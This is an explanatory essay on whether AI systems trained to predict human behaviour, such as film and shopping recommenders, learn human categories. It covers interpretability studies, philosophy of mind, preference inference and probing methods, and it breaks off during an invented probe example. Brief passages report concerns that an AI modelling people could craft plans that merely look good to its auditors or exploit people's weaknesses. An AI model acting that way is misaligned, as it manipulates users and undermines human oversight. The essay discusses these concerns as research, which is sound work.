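# Do AI systems trained to predict human behaviour learn human categories?

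## What is being asked, and about which systems?

A behaviour-modelling system is an AI system trained to predict or reproduce what people do, such as which film they will watch, which advertisement they will click, how much they will bet on a poker hand, or which of two gambles they will take in a laboratory. Online shops and streaming services have relied on such systems for more than two decades. The systems compute their predictions from internal quantities that no engineer chose by hand. It is not obvious whether these quantities correspond to categories people think with, such as "horror film", "bluff" or "belief", or are merely useful for prediction and have no name in any human language.

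In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) trained two film recommenders on MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million film ratings. They discarded the star scores and kept only which films each person had rated, so the models had no titles, plots or genre labels. In each model they found a direction, meaning a particular combination of the model's internal numbers, that responds to horror films. In the simpler recommender, the fifty films with the strongest response are all tagged "Horror" in the MovieLens catalogue. In the other, 48 of the fifty are.

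A list of fifty titles cannot show whether the model has the category a person has in mind when she says she can't stand horror. Her category also includes things such as a sense of which films are borderline and the idea that horror films are meant to frighten, and the model may have nothing comparable.

### From a rating log to a direction

The simpler recommender assigns a list of 20 numbers to every user and another to every film. A fixed-length list of this sort is an embedding. It is one form of representation, the wider word for any pattern of numbers inside a trained model that stands for an input, a person or a situation. To predict how well user *u* and film *i* suit each other, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

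score(*u*, *i*) = *u*₁*i*₁ + *u*₂*i*₂ + … + *u*₂₀*i*₂₀

Training raises the score of pairs that occur in the log and lowers the score of sampled pairs that do not. Two films with nearly the same audience must then score high with the same users, which is easiest to achieve if their lists are similar. If people who rate one horror film tend to rate others, the lists for horror films become more alike, although the log does not describe the films' content.

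None of the embedding's twenty entries has to represent horror by itself. Arviv and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few active directions. They then had the language model GPT-4.5 name each direction from its top films, so the recommender supplied the grouping but not the word "horror".

Shopping records yield similar groupings. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, studied 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 US consumers. They treat a shopper's embedding as approximately a weighted sum, **u** ≈ Σ *w*ₖ**d**ₖ, where **d**ₖ is the average embedding of purchases typical of one "behavioural mode" and *w*ₖ is that mode's share of the shopper's behaviour. For example, a shopper's weights might be 0.7 for dog lover and 0.3 for new parent. However, they built the embeddings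 from counts over 1,864 product categories, so the input already contained a human sorting of goods. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, avoided this by training only on which customers had rated which items in Amazon's fashion department. They still found directions for women's products, and changing the strength of those directions changed the mix of men's and women's items in the recommendations.

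### Three kinds of human category

Film genres and poker hands are both categories of things, although the rules of poker define a flush exactly and horror has no exact definition. For categories of things, a model can usually be checked against an outside standard, such as a catalogue tag or the rulebook.

Other categories, such as belief, desire and intention, explain why people act as they do. The everyday practice of explaining actions this way is called folk psychology. "Bluff" is one of these categories, although it looks like a description of a bet. A large bet on a weak hand is a bluff if the player means to scare the others into folding, and a blunder if she has misread her cards. The betting record is the same in both cases because it doesn't include intentions. A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents bluffing therefore has to decide what would count as representing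 it.

Psychologists have added their own categories to summarise how people choose. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. A learning rate, usually written α, is the fraction by which a person corrects an expectation after each outcome: new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate). The participants in an experiment need not have heard of either. If a model fitted to their choices contains something like a learning rate, it matches a scientific theory of those people, but this doesn't show that it divides up the world as they do.

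### What everyday categories are like

In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch reviewed several years of experiments on how people sort ordinary objects. She concluded that most categories lack clear-cut boundaries and that membership comes in degrees. A robin, for example, is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. People agree closely on such rankings, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. Rosch and Mervis noted that the ratings also predict performance in other tasks, such as how quickly people confirm that something belongs to a category and which members children learn first. People can say that a penguin is technically a bird, but saying the same of a robin sounds wrong. The typical members are those that share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with neighbouring categories.

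Categories also come at different levels of generality, and people favour one level, called the basic level. Rosch's group asked people to list everything true of items in nine taxonomies, including furniture, tools and birds. People listed very few attributes for "furniture", many for "chair", and hardly more for "kitchen chair". Comparisons of body movements and outline shapes identified the same level. Rosch (1976) explained it by two opposed pressures. Finer categories allow more predictions about an object, while coarser ones save the effort of drawing distinctions that don't matter. The basic level varies somewhat. For plants, the researchers had expected it to be "oak", but for their subjects it was "tree", apparently because they knew too little about trees. A customer in a furniture shop will also use finer categories than "chair".

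These findings make the match in the opening case look less complete. A catalogue tag either applies to a film or doesn't. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) trained a different kind of recommender on a larger MovieLens set. Its best horror direction had a correlation of 0.708 with the horror tag, while its best drama direction had a correlation of 0.315 with the drama tag. These correlations measure agreement with the tags, but they don't show whether the horror direction ranks films as viewers would, from the most typical horror films to those that are only technically horror. There is a similar gap for category levels. Kozaczuk and colleagues define their behavioural modes so that one can merge or split them at will, and nothing in that definition corresponds to a basic level.

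Rosch wrote that typicality ratings constrain theories of mental representation but don't amount to one, and that talk of "the prototype" of a category is a convenient fiction. Noba's textbook module *Categories and Concepts* still presents rival accounts, in which people learn either a summary description of a category or a set of remembered examples. Because the format of human representations is unsettled, we can't compare it with the format of a model's. We can compare how people and models grade examples and where they draw category boundaries. Rosch's evidence on the basic level also comes from concrete objects, which she chose because they were easy to study, so "belief" or "bluff" may not have the same structure.

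### Representing a category and sorting by it

A model can represent a category that people use without itself dividing the world that way. For example, someone predicting the behaviour of a keen believer in astrology should keep track of star signs, because the believer does and may drop a plan over a bad horoscope. But the forecaster need not sort anyone by star sign for their own purposes.

The difference is fairly clear in poker, where a model could represent whether an opponent thinks a bet is a bluff without representing whether it is one, or the reverse. It is less clear in film recommendation, because the system only predicts films' audiences. The horror direction could reflect viewers' own idea of horror, or it could mark a set of films that share an audience and happen to coincide with the genre. A film that viewers call horror but that mostly comedy fans watch would help distinguish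 the two. One of the directions that Arviv and colleagues found picks out very popular films of any genre, so shared content is not the only basis for these groupings, though "blockbuster" is also a category people use.

Researchers also disagree about whether language models have theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that this is largely because researchers have not settled whether the models should match people's behaviour or the computations that produce it.

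### What the training data allow one to conclude

The relevant studies use systems trained on data from four quite different sources, but people often cite the studies as if they were interchangeable.

Only systems trained on real human behaviour, such as the MovieLens and Amazon recommenders, test the question directly. If one of them learns a human category that nobody supplied through labels, then the regularities in people's behaviour were enough to produce it. I would put most weight on such cases if the report had plenty of evidence.

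Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, could find no large and complete collection of poker hands, so they trained their model on more than two million hands played by simulated players. Each simulated player estimated its chance of winning and acted on that estimate, adjusted for a randomly assigned playing style. If the trained model represents the chance of winning, then a model can learn the quantity that players act on by predicting their play. We could not conclude anything about human players from this, because they may not reason from that quantity at all.

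An advantage of simulation is that the researchers know the right answer. Kozaczuk and colleagues had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 invented shoppers, each with a known mixture of 75 modes such as "dog lover". Their method recovered 73 of the modes from a recommender trained on those histories. This result supports the method but does not establish whether real shoppers have such modes.

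In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, with no data from people. A human category that appears in such a program can't have come from human behaviour, and probably comes from the game itself. If betting on weak hands makes money in poker, for example, a program may discover this, as people did. Self-play is therefore good evidence about which categories anyone needs to do a task well, but we can learn little from it about which ones a model picks up from people.

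Language models are trained on general text, which contains words like "horror" and "bluff" and many explanations of them. Finding one of these categories inside a language model therefore tells us little about whether a model could learn it from clicks or bets alone. Some researchers take a language model and train it further on choices from psychology experiments, which makes it hard to know whether a category came from the text or the choices.

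### Why alignment researchers ask

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, which requires some account of what that is. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong set out an agenda for turning a person's preferences into a single utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that an AI could act on. He locates preferences inside people's mental models, because he had helped to prove that behaviour alone does not determine what an agent wants. His basic unit is the partial preference, in which someone imagines two situations that differ in one respect, say being rich and being poor, and marks one as better.

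An AI following this agenda would have to work out which internal variable in a human mind stands for "rich", and Armstrong proposes to judge candidates by how well they predict the real-world facts. He warns that human concepts rely on associations that hold in normal experience but could fail in an unfamiliar enough future. People associate "natural" products with being healthy, traditional and non-polluting, for example, but a future product might have only some of these qualities. A model that agrees with people about every product now on sale might still disagree with them about such a product.

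Armstrong also argued that the machine would need a theory of mind, which somebody would have to build in deliberately. People understand one another without effort but cannot explain how, and such abilities have often been hard to program. A commenter said the same is true of recognising cats in pictures, where general learning methods beat hand-built ones. The reply was that such methods might work for theory of mind too, given the right training data, but that human preferences would remain underdefined.

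Performance results now support the commenter's side more than they used to. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Siy, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on nested reasoning of the form "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM performed at or near adult level, though nobody had programmed a theory of mind into them. But Hu and colleagues regard the evidence on language models as mixed overall. The five models also learned from text, in which people constantly explain each other's behaviour, so the result leaves open whether training on a log of purchases or bets would produce the same ability.

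Armstrong sees a model that shares human categories as something to aim for. Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give reasons to be wary of one in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. Their main argument is that an AI's work is harder to audit if the AI models people. If an AI without such a model designs a city's transit system and the plan looks good to the people who check it, that is decent evidence that the plan is good. With a model of people, the AI may have produced a plan that looks good because it knows what people approve of, so the check is weaker evidence. They add that software errors do more damage in a system that knows how people make mistakes, since it can use that knowledge to manipulate them. More tentatively, they suggest that a detailed enough model of a person might itself have morally relevant experiences,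 or might contain something that pursues its own goals.

Kumar and Garrabrant think human models are hard to avoid, because most useful tasks concern people and even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever designed it. But they think an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to form a model of humans than one trained on human text and video. They define a human model as any model of human behaviour, which includes a film recommender. How much their worries apply to such a system depends on what it represents. Information that a person watches horror films gives some power to influence her, but information about her beliefs and fears would give much more.

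## Does predicting people well require human categories?

Philosophers were debating whether good predictions of people depend on categories such as belief well before the first film recommenders. They wanted to know whether beliefs and desires exist, and much of the debate concerned how well people predict one another by assuming they do. Writers on AI have since added arguments about what any learner would extract from the same data, and researchers have tested a simpler case in which the model predicts planets instead of people.

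### What a perfect physicist would miss

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described how people ordinarily predict each other. We treat a person as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe given what she has seen and what she ought to want, and expect her to act on those beliefs to get what she wants. Dennett calls this the intentional strategy. He contrasts it with prediction from physics and from design. We use design to predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it.

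Robert Nozick had raised a difficulty for this view. He imagined Martians who know so much physics that they can predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They never need to think of us as believing anything, so perhaps belief is only something that observers with limited minds need. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They might watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords move, without seeing that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

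Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner take a phone call. Her replies make clear that the caller is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up some wine. The human immediately predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating many things, including how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away.

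Applied to trained systems, the argument would have four steps:

1. Human behaviour has regularities that survive changes in physical detail. However the broker places the order, the market reacts in the same way.
2. Only talk of beliefs and desires captures some of these regularities.
3. A predictor with limited data and computing power cannot work from the physical details, so it has to rely on the regularities.
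4. A limited predictor that does well must therefore contain something that does the work of beliefs and desires.

Dennett argues for the first two steps, and the third is true of every real system. The simpler MovieLens recommender, for example, has only twenty numbers for each user, too few to describe anyone's particles. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system may be able to rely on regularities other than the ones human categories capture. A purchase log also already omits much of the physical detail. It records that someone ordered 500 shares but not how her fingers moved, so a model trained on it can't make the Martians' mistake. The model could still have no representation of the belief behind the order.

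Dennett also admits that the intentional strategy is bad at fine detail. It can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, though it may predict that he won't buy utilities today. Advertisers want to know which of several similar products a person will click on, and the strategy helps much less with this than with Mrs Gardner's dinner.

### Two ways to get rich from the same data

Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. Sending a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits if each dot is sent separately. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, a rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions is much shorter. Folk psychology passes this test easily. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick flies at her, whereas predicting it by tracing the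 light into her eyes and the signals along her nerves is hopeless in practice.

However, the same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that it will often be wrong. Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both get rich. Brown may say that his pattern is more real, but Jones can reply that he would have gone broke if his own pattern were an illusion.

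If folk psychology is Jones's pattern, a trained model could be in Brown's position. It can do far more calculation than a person can, and it may find regularities in behaviour that we dismiss as whim. Dennett accepted that two rival interpretations of a person might be about equally good, but he thought the chance of their being radically different was negligible in practice for creatures as complex as us. That seems reasonable when both interpretations use beliefs and desires, but less so when one of them uses neither and predicts only clicks.

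### Why different learners might agree

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, people and models that learn about the same part of the world should end up with many of the same concepts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed the hypothesis in the early 2020s, and it combines three claims. First, the details of most systems matter little to anything far away, and a short summary carries nearly all of what does matter. For example, you can work out how hard a gas pushes on a piston from its temperature, volume and amount, without tracking individual molecules. Second, learners of very different designs will find these summaries because they help with prediction. Third, everyday human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind.

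In a more exact version, a good summary Λ of several observations *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ makes them roughly independent of one another:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | Λ) ≈ P(*x*₁ | Λ) × … × P(*x*ₙ | Λ)

It should also be possible to work out Λ when one of the observations is missing. "New parent" roughly meets both conditions. Once we know that a shopper has a new baby, knowing that she bought nappies adds little to our prediction of whether she will buy a pushchair. If we didn't know about the nappies, we could still infer the baby from the pushchair and the night light. Computing something like "new parent" would therefore help a model predict her purchases, even if nobody gives the model that label.

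Kaj Sotala (2015) discussed a similar idea in *Concept Safety*, that for a given task and kind of data, there may be a best way to organise the data, which learners will tend to find. A commenter thought this followed from the notion of an optimum. He argued that real learners never reach the optimum but should become more alike as they approach it. His example was vision, where the first stage of the brain's visual cortex and the first layer of many image-recognition networks use similar filters.

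Sotala replied that people and AI systems would share concepts only if two further assumptions held: that the same organisation is best for both brain cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. Sotala doubted that the first was literally true and expected the second to fail for recent activities such as abstract mathematics. The same exchange touched on whether people have an evolved, specialised capacity for reasoning about each other. If they do, our categories for minds may come partly from that capacity and partly from the behaviour we observe. AI systems would then be more likely to converge on "new parent" than on "belief".

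People and models also learn from different data. We learn about each other from faces, voices and conversation, while a recommender may have only a list of item numbers. In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that a simple thermostat has no concept of heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If we gave it eyes that notice shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, it would fit hardly any other job, and we could reasonably call its internal states beliefs about heat. A film recommender trained only on item numbers resembles the simple thermostat, because it would work just as well if the numbers stood for restaurants with the same pattern of visits. If human categories do emerge, we should therefore expect more of them in models trained on richer and more varied data.

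### Reasons to expect other categories

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that folk psychology is an empirical theory, and probably a false one. He argued that it explains little about sleep, mental illness, memory or learning, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and fits badly with neuroscience. He expected it to be abandoned, as alchemy was. If he is right, we have no special reason to expect a system that forms its own categories to settle on belief and desire.

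In a 1979 passage quoted by Dennett, Churchland called folk psychology "a marvelous intellectual achievement" and thought that no scientific rival had yet surpassed it. The best available theory can still have the wrong basic categories. But Churchland's examples of its failures, such as sleep, are quite different from what most behaviour-modelling systems predict. An online shop needs to predict ordinary purposeful action, which folk psychology handles much better. A better theory might also keep improved versions of belief and desire, so folk psychology's weaknesses don't show that a good predictor would do without them.

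Charlie Steiner, who writes about alignment, argues more modestly that a model of people that is best for one use will generally not be best for others. He distinguishes four uses: predicting what people do, choosing good actions, matching the way we talk and think about each other, and understanding how the mind works. Advertising is mostly about prediction. Matching our intuitions is a separate aim, which a designer may have to pursue on purpose. For example, if a law forbade a company to judge customers by some characteristic, its engineers might make the model represent that characteristic explicitly so that they could remove its influence. Steiner's point is a reason not to presume that good predictors will match our categories, but it doesn't establish how much the two would differ.

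*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related argument using the example of an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. Learning this would not make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. People often predict anger by letting themselves feel a little of it, which works because all human brains are built alike. A language model starts out nothing like a brain, so it does not have this shortcut.

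An actress can play a drunk character while sober, which is a good reason to doubt that a predictor becomes like the people it predicts. But she still needs some notion of drunkenness, just as someone predicting what a believer in astrology will do has to keep track of star signs.

### One shopper, three explanations

So far the question has been whether beliefs and desires would help a predictor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, whether a person's behaviour is enough to determine what she wants. In their model, a policy π specifies what the person would do in every situation. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her reasoning, including her mistakes.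 The pair (*p*, *R*) explains her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

Their first theorem is that any reward function can be part of such an explanation. The proof is that, for any *R*, if *p* is the planner that ignores its input and always produces π, then *p*(*R*) = π.

Consider a shopper who comes across chocolate in two places. When it is on a shelf at the back of the shop, she walks past. When it is next to the till, she buys it. Most of us would say that she would rather not eat chocolate but gives in when it is under her nose. Three other explanations fit her behaviour exactly:

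| Explanation | How she chooses | Reward for what she does | Reward for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward *R* | Takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational, with reward −*R* | Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent, with zero reward | Follows fixed rules and ignores reward | 0 | 0 |

All three shoppers buy at the till, but for different reasons. For the rational shopper, buying scores 1 and leaving scores 0, and she picks the higher score. For the anti-rational shopper, buying scores −1 and leaving scores 0, and she always picks the lower score. The indifferent shopper follows a rule to buy at the till. Each shopper's way of choosing also leads her to walk past the back shelf.

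Observing her more would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation she could face. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The explanations differ only in what they imply would be good for her. A shop that accepted the rational explanation would leave the chocolate by the till, while one that accepted the common-sense explanation would have reason to move it.

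### Why simplicity does not pick the human explanation

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Their argument starts from the fact that any explanation yields the policy once one applies the planner to the reward. That takes only a short extra instruction, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself:

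*K*(*p*, *R*) ≥ *K*(π) − a small constant

In the other direction, a few lines of code are enough to turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. For each of them,

*K*(*p*, *R*) ≤ *K*(π) + a small constant

All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Every explanation also has a mirror image that reverses both the reward and the planner's response to it. The two reversals cancel out, so the mirror image predicts the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. Even if someone found the common-sense account of the shopper, they could not use simplicity to choose it over an account on which she wants the opposite.

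Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the human explanation is more complex than the three in the table, because a full account of someone's irrationality has to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgements may change. The conjecture seems plausible to me, although the mirror-image result doesn't depend on it. All the results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the human explanation is a single character long.

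The distinction between wanting something and falling for a trick can be useless for prediction even when it matters a great deal to the person. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that picks one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that appeal to a user's preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that she watches to the end is

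*e*^(−Δ*R*² − Δ*p*²)

where Δ*R* is the distance between the video and her preferences, and Δ*p* is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. The two distances play the same role in the formula. A system that starts out knowing her preferences is therefore exactly as successful as one that starts out knowing her weaknesses.

A system that knew both got simulated users to finish about 77% of videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. One that always chose the video they would most enjoy got them to finish only about 46%, but left them better off. Gorman and Armstrong built the symmetry into the simulation, so it can't show that real viewing records have it. It does show how a system could predict viewing very well without separating what people like from what hooks them.

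### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about what can be inferred from behaviour, but a trained network may contain more structure than its predictions require. The shortest program that reproduces a person's policy might first compute what she wants and then how she would pursue it.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how this could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens would beat her. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. We could tell which if we could read the procedure in her head. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants the money.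 If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants to flatter him. The same approach could work on a trained model, as long as we can establish that an internal variable represents the chance of winning.

People also say why they do things. The shopper might tell a friend that she wishes the shop would move the chocolate. Her remark is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it too, because an anti-rational shopper would say the same. To infer what she wants from her remark, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say about their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and they think people share many of them, which would explain why we often agree about who is being irrational.

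Gorman and Armstrong note that people often don't state what they really want, and that Netflix eventually found viewing behaviour more useful to its business than ratings. Still, a language model could learn how humans separate desires from errors, because its training text includes many cases of people calling each other's actions mistakes. The theorem is a more serious obstacle for a model trained only on purchases.

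### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's force

It is hard to say what the correct underlying account of human behaviour would be, but we have one for the motion of the planets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a model that predicts accurately has also learned the causes of what it predicts. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those shapes by a force. The paper examines whether a model that predicts as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's explanation.

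They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

Researchers tested what a model of orbits had learned by looking at how it generalised from a little new information. They made 100 small datasets, each of which assigned values to orbits according to the true masses, velocities and positions. They trained a copy of the model on each dataset and examined its predictions for other orbits. If the model relied on these Newtonian quantities, it should make similar predictions for orbits where the quantities are similar. It often made different predictions for such orbits, and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

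The researchers also trained the model to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula to summarise its predictions. According to Newton, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them sensible. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19*m*₁. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, velocities and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

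Vafa and colleagues also ran a version with two bodies of comparable mass, and the result was still poor. This weakens the objection that the model had no chance to learn a light planet's mass because the planet's path reveals almost nothing about it.

They found a more informative failure with Othello, a board game in which players place tiles and flip their opponent's. Their models almost always proposed legal moves. When the researchers had one of the models reconstruct the board, it often got tiles wrong, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board often matched those on the real one. The models tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves, keeping only as much information about the board as their training task required.

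### From planets to people

The Othello result suggests that a model trained to predict only a customer's next purchase may not learn differences between customers that don't affect that purchase. Suppose one customer buys nappies for her baby and another buys them for a friend's. If they are equally likely to buy the same thing next, distinguishing them would do little to improve the model's predictions. Their purchases will diverge over a longer period, so the difference should help a model that has to predict a whole year. How much of a person's situation a model represents may therefore depend on how far ahead it has to predict.

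A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason to think that such design choices matter. It traced part of the failure on orbits to how the original model received its data. That model had 7,000 separate symbols for each coordinate and never properly learned which were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer ordinary numbers, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions it could see. When it could see only two, they could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.999). When it could see 100, this fell to about 0.9, but they could now read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998. The models that saw more positions also predicted better.

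So better prediction was associated with Kepler's concept, and Newton's appeared when the model could see very little of the past. This counts against the idea that good prediction leads to the deepest explanation. It fits the natural abstraction hypothesis better, since an ellipse is also a human concept and the models arrived at it without being taught. But reading a quantity from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it, so this evidence differs in kind from that of Vafa and colleagues.

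These findings may not apply to people. A planet's past path is enough to predict its future path, so ignoring force does little harm to a model's predictions. But a person who learns that a product is dangerous may abandon a habit of many years, and a model given only her past purchases will predict her behaviour wrongly. Because prediction from habit fails more often with people, learning the causes of behaviour would improve a model's predictions more. However, those causes often don't show up in a purchase log until after the behaviour has changed. And if a model of people turned out to have no concept of belief, we could not be as sure that the model was wrong. The researchers built Newton's law into the simulated planets, so they know it holds there, whereas Churchland could take the missing concept as support for his view.

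### What each side expects to find inside a model

If Wentworth is right, separately trained models of different designs should arrive at similar representations, and many of these should correspond to things people have words for, such as being a new parent. Dennett's argument implies that a model trained on rich enough data should also represent what a person believes separately from what is true. Changing the representation of a single belief should alter the model's predictions about many actions, because a belief affects everything a person does about the matter.

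If the sceptics are right, a model's representations would be organised around whatever affects the next click or purchase. The model would represent people with different motives the same way as long as they behaved the same way. A single direction in its representations might combine a taste for thrillers with a weakness for cliffhangers. Some human categories would still appear where they helped prediction, but whether they appeared might depend on the length of the customer's history or the format of the data.

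Philosophers who accept that beliefs exist also disagree about where to look for them. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs must correspond to definite structures in the brain. Dennett thought that the patterns in people's behaviour could arise from many small processes, none of which resembles a belief, much as a bird's wing works according to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. If Dennett is right, a model could predict people as though it kept track of their beliefs, and a search for a "belief" direction might still find nothing.

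In that case it would be better to examine the model's predictions. Suppose two regular customers stop ordering from an online shop. One has changed her address to a country where it doesn't deliver. The other last clicked on a news story that wrongly reported that the shop had closed. A model that groups customers only by their recent orders would treat both as lapsed. But if a model had learned something like the category of belief, it should predict that an email saying the shop is still open will bring back the second customer but not the first.

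## How can a match with human categories be tested?

The email to the lapsed customers would test a model only by its predictions. Most studies also look inside the model, and what they find can match a human category at three levels.

A category is *decodable* if someone can read it from the model's representations. For example, a simple formula might return "horror" when given the numbers that a recommender stores for *Halloween*. A category is *used* if the model's predictions depend on it, so that removing the information about horror would change what the recommender offers to horror fans. A category has the *same shape* as a human one if its boundaries and inner structure are similar. *Halloween* would count as a more typical horror film than a horror comedy, and films that people disagree about calling horror would fall near the boundary.

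A match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at another. A network can carry information from its input that never affects its output, so a category that can be decoded from the network may still be unused. A model can also use a category whose boundaries differ from the human one, such as a horror category that includes slasher films but leaves out ghost stories.

| Test | What the researcher does | Level it can establish |
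|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a small model to read a chosen category from the representations | Decodable |
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits the representations into directions and labels them | Decodable |
| Intervention | Changes a representation and observes the predictions | Used |
| Representational similarity analysis | Compares the distances between items for people and for the model | Same shape, in part |
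| Typicality and boundary ratings | Compares how people and the model grade examples | Same shape |

### Reading a category with a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property from another model's representations. They leave the larger model as it is, record its representation **h** for many inputs, label each input, and fit the probe to predict the labels. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

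P(horror | **h**) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training sets the constant *b* and the weights **w**, with one weight for each number in **h**. The weights define a direction, and the probe in effect measures how far **h** lies along it.

Larger probes put one or more layers of computation between **h** and the answer, and those layers can supply a concept that **h** lacks. For example, a poker model's representation might record a player's cards without marking that they form a flush. A large probe could learn from the labels what a flush is, then identify flushes from the cards. It would score almost perfectly even though the concept was in the probe and not in the poker model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that this can happen whenever a representation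 keeps all the information in the input, since a powerful enough probe can then learn any task.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to detect whether a probe is memorising tags rather than finding them in the model. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. For comparison, they invented a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the grammatical tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

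| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 units can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

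Control tasks also have a weakness. Accuracy on random labels is supposed to depend only on the probe, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when a randomised model replaced the trained one. Some representations make words easier to tell apart, which makes it easier for the probe to memorise their labels. Selectivity therefore reflects the representation as well as the probe, so researchers need other comparisons too.

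Suppose a researcher studies a recommender that reads people's viewing histories. She records its representation 10,000 times, each time just after someone has watched a film, and trains a large probe to tell whether the film was horror. On viewings she kept back for testing, the probe is right 96% of the time. She then runs four controls, with these (invented) results:

| Comparison | Accuracy |
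|---|---|
| Probe on the trained recommender | 96% |
| Majority guess: always "not horror" | 90% |
| Same probe on an untrained copy of the network | 95% |
| Same probe on the raw input, the film's catalogue number | 96% |
| Same probe with a random label for each film | 95% |

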